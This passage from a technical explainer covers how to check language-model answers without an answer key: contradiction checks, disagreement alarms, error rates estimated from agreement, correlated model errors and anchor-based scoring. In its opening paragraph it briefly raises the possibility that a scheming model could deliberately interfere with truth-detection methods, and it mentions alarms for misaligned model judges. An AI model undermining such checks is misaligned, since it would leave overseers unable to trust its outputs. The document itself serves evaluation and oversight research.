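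Reading activations avoids relying on what a model says. In the closest test of this so far, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of contrast-consistent search went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions at the start had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar prompt rather than a tendency to copy false answers. Burns and colleagues did not test models that lie, and neither did Canavan and colleagues, who note that a scheming model might deliberately interfere with methods like these.

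## Checking the result without an answer key

Someone who cannot grade a set of answers can still count its contradictions, compare answers from different sources, and see how much the solution changes when its inputs change. None of these checks measures accuracy directly, which requires at least a few questions with independently established answers.

### Contradictions as a one-sided test

A contradiction proves that a model has made a mistake, even on questions that nobody can answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. Argentina's chance of getting through the group stage must be at least as high, because no team can win without getting through it. If the forecaster puts that chance below 50%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though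 nobody can yet tell which.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" looks for contradictions in the ratings of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. Even a beginner can see that at least one rating in each of these roughly 180 cases is wrong. A search designed to find contradictions found the most severe ones up to nine times as often as random sampling did, so a low contradiction rate on random questions may be misleading.

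The proof works only if the rule has no exceptions, unlike "birds fly".

Finding no contradictions doesn't prove that the answers are correct. Paleka and colleagues, who continued this work, note that a forecaster could pass the checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence by answering 50% to every question.

Some checks are also easy to pass by luck. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* gives a negation check an informativeness of 1.0 and a transitivity check about 0.193. These figures match the information in each rule, measured in bits, since negation excludes half of the possible combinations of answers and transitivity excludes one in eight. Random answers would pass 20 independent transitivity checks about 7% of the time, but would pass 20 independent negation checks only about once in a million tries.

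Consistency also depends on how a question is reworded. When Gu and Chen tested GPT-5.4-mini, it was 26.3 percentage points more consistent on questions put into the passive voice than on the type of logical rewording it handled worst. A test that changes only the style of a question can therefore miss many contradictions.

Some checks predict accuracy better than others. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues compared, violations of a rule about conditional probabilities correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be more accurate.

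After joint inference, a useful consistency test must either check the raw answers or use rules that the solver did not receive. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases. But strong violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and consistency with Bayes' rule did not improve.

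### What disagreement rules out

Disagreement between two sources limits how accurate they can both be. Suppose two models label the same 100 statements true or false and disagree on 30. On each of those 30, one of the models is wrong, so together they make at least 30 errors and cannot both be right 90% of the time. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks whether any answer key would give every model at least that accuracy. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) applies the alarm to models that grade other models, and reports that it gives no false positives.

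The alarm can still miss bad models. Corrada-Emmanuel counts 286 possible results for one model on a ten-question test with two possible labels. Once we know the model gave one label four times and the other six, 35 remain, including a perfect score and a score of zero. If several models agree on every question, they could all be right or all be wrong.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

With three or more sources, agreement can provide an estimate of each source's error rate, provided that their errors are independent. Two sources agree on a true-or-false question when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, the share of questions on which they agree, a₁₂, satisfies

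2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Three sources give three such equations. For example, if sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, their error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, assuming all three do better than chance.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) tested this approach on classifiers from NELL. NELL's designers had aimed for independent errors, but pairs of classifiers erred together roughly nine times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Error-rate estimates that assumed independence were off by up to 2.8 percentage points on average. The average error fell to at most 0.5 points when the method instead chose the error rates that fit the observed agreement with the least dependence between classifiers.

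In a 2017 paper with the same main title, Platanios, Poon and colleagues added logical constraints between categories. Their method has six parts:

1. Several classifiers estimate the probability that a phrase belongs to each category. The program has to infer the true labels and each classifier's error rate for each category.
2. One group of rules links the classifiers' outputs to the true labels. If a classifier is right, the true label matches its output, and if it is wrong, the true label is the opposite. Together, these rules work like a vote that gives more weight to classifiers with lower error rates.
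3. An exclusion rule covers categories that cannot overlap. If a sparrow is really a bird and a classifier labels it a fish, this raises the classifier's estimated error rate for fish.
4. A subset rule covers categories that contain others. If a shark is really a fish and a classifier denies that it is an animal, this raises the classifier's estimated error rate for animals.
5. Another rule, which can have a lower weight, favours the classifiers' outputs over their opposites. Without it, reversing every label and replacing each error rate e with 1 − e could fit equally well.
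6. Probabilistic soft logic finds the labels and error rates that best satisfy all the rules together.

In an illustration, one classifier gives a sparrow a 26% chance of being a bird and another gives it 84%. The program estimates the chance at 75%, and the two classifiers' error rates for birds at 57% and 9%.

Platanios and colleagues tested the method on 553,940 noun phrases with six NELL classifiers. One test used seven mutually exclusive categories, such as birds, cities and rivers. The other used a small hierarchy with both kinds of constraint. They call their measure of error a mean but define it as a sum. On that definition, the estimates missed the true error rates by a total of 0.152 in the first test and 0.180 in the second, or about 2.5 and 3 percentage points per classifier. The best rival methods had totals of 0.229 and 0.291.

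These results suggest that error rates can be estimated well without labels, but they don't isolate the effect of the constraints, because the researchers did not run their method without constraints on the same tests. On two other datasets that had no constraints, the method also estimated error rates better than competing methods, though by smaller margins. The inferred labels were far from perfect. The area under their precision-recall curve, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.508 in the first test and 0.615 in the second.

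The method infers accuracy from agreement, which fails when sources share errors. Suppose three sources give the same wrong answer to 20% of questions, and each makes independent errors on 10% of the rest. Each is wrong 28% of the time. But any two agree on 85.6% of the questions, so the formula gives each an error rate of only 7.8%. Constraints can expose the shared errors only if those errors conflict with other answers.

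Language models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Using models from different families may not solve the problem, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between error correlation within families and across them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. An error rate estimated from agreement among language models is therefore likely to be too low.

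### Scoring anchors before and after

Anchors do not depend on this assumption. The chemist from the first section could add questions about well-studied compounds to the constraint graph, treat their answers as unknown, and score the model's answers before and after joint inference. These questions must not include anchors held fixed during inference, which would always score 100%, or any questions used to set the weights.

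Here is an invented example with 200 anchors:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 132 | 8 | 140 |
| Wrong before | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 76%. The uncertainty in this gain depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If joint inference corrects f answers and spoils s out of n anchors, the 95% margin of error on the gain is approximately

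1.96 × √[f + s − (f − s)²/n] / n.

With 20 answers corrected and 8 spoiled, the gain is 6 percentage points and the margin of error is 5.1, so the true gain is probably between 0.9 and 11.1 points. If joint inference had corrected 40 answers and spoiled 28, the gain would still be 6 points, but the margin would be 8.0 and the result would be compatible with no gain.

The formula assumes that the anchors are independent. Suppose they consist of five questions about each of 40 compounds, and the changes within a compound have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula used earlier for paraphrases, the 200 anchors are equivalent to about 67 independent ones. The margin grows to 8.9 points, which is more than the gain. Even if the anchors were independent and answers changed at the same rate, confirming a gain of 3 points would take about 600 anchors.

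Anchors can also have wrong answers. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error* flagged 5.5% of the items in its answer key as possible mistakes. At that rate, 11 of the 200 anchors would be doubtful, almost as many as the net gain of 12. The chemist should check a sample of the anchors, including some whose answers did not change.

Anchors tend to be easier than the questions of interest, because people have already been able to answer them. They also may not expose a model that only repeats accepted opinion. Testing a random sample of the new compounds in the laboratory would be a better check. Checking the answers most likely to be wrong, as Bilgic and Getoor did, may correct more mistakes, but it gives a biased estimate of overall accuracy.

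### Changing the inputs

Reversing a confident answer, holding it fixed and solving again can reveal a fragile solution, even with few anchors. Some of the answer's direct consequences will normally change too, but if 80 out of 300 other answers change, the solution depends heavily on the reversed answer, and the chemist should verify it. If the total penalty under the log-odds objective rises only from 41.2 to 41.9, the new set of answers is about half as probable as the old one, so the evidence only slightly favours the old one. If reversing well-connected answers never changes any others, the constraints may be too weak to matter.

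The chemist can also remove one class of constraints, or halve its weights, and solve again. If accuracy on the anchors rises, that suggests those constraints were doing harm. It is also a bad sign if many answers change when the only constraints removed are doubtful ones, such as rules that a model wrote and nobody checked. The removed rules can serve as a test, because the solver no longer enforces them. If the new solution often breaks them, the remaining constraints have not made the answers consistent in general.

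Methods that search from random starting labels, such as ICM, need several runs. It is a bad sign if the runs reach similar scores but disagree on many answers, or if the highest-scoring run is not the most accurate on the anchors. The chemist should also score the anchors during each run, because accuracy rose and then collapsed in the failed reruns of ICM. If the chemist uses these anchors to decide when to stop, the final accuracy should be measured on a separate set. An exact solver may return the same solution every time, so a better test is to rerun it with slightly different confidences or without a random tenth of the questions.

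The search can also overuse one label. Wen and colleagues added constraints to ICM to prevent this. The chemist can track the share of "true" labels during the search and compare it with the share among the raw answers and in a random sample of anchors. A rise from 50% to 90% would be a warning if about half of the anchors are true. For comparisons asked in both orders, the first option should win about half the time, whatever the truth is.

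The solution may also track a feature other than truth, such as the length of a statement or how widely people believe it. To test this, the chemist can score the anchors on which the feature and the truth disagree. If 60 anchors contradict a popular belief and the solution matches the belief on 45 of them, a good overall score doesn't show that the solution tracks truth. The chemist can also add a randomly chosen expert opinion to the prompts, as in the experiments with Alice and the professor, and see whether the labels change to match it. Canavan and colleagues warn that without labels for the task itself, such failures may go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

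### What a study should report

A study of joint inference should give readers enough information to tell a gain in accuracy from a gain in consistency:

- The model and its version, the prompts, the number of questions, and how the researchers measured confidence.
- The source of each class of constraint, its weight, the share of a checked sample that was false, and whether any constraint used the answer key.
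- All labelled data that influenced the settings, the stopping point or the choice of method.
- The number of anchors held fixed and the number kept back, how the researchers chose them, who established their answers, and how their difficulty compares with that of the other questions.
- Accuracy on the kept-back anchors before and after, with the numbers corrected and spoiled and a margin of error that allows for linked questions.
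- The accuracy of simpler methods with the same number of model calls, such as majority voting.
- Consistency on rules the solver used and, separately, on rules it did not.
- The results of the reversal, removal and restart tests, including every run and not only the best.
- The share of each label before and after, and how closely the solution follows other features that the researchers tested.
- The full list of changed answers with their original confidences, so that others can check them.
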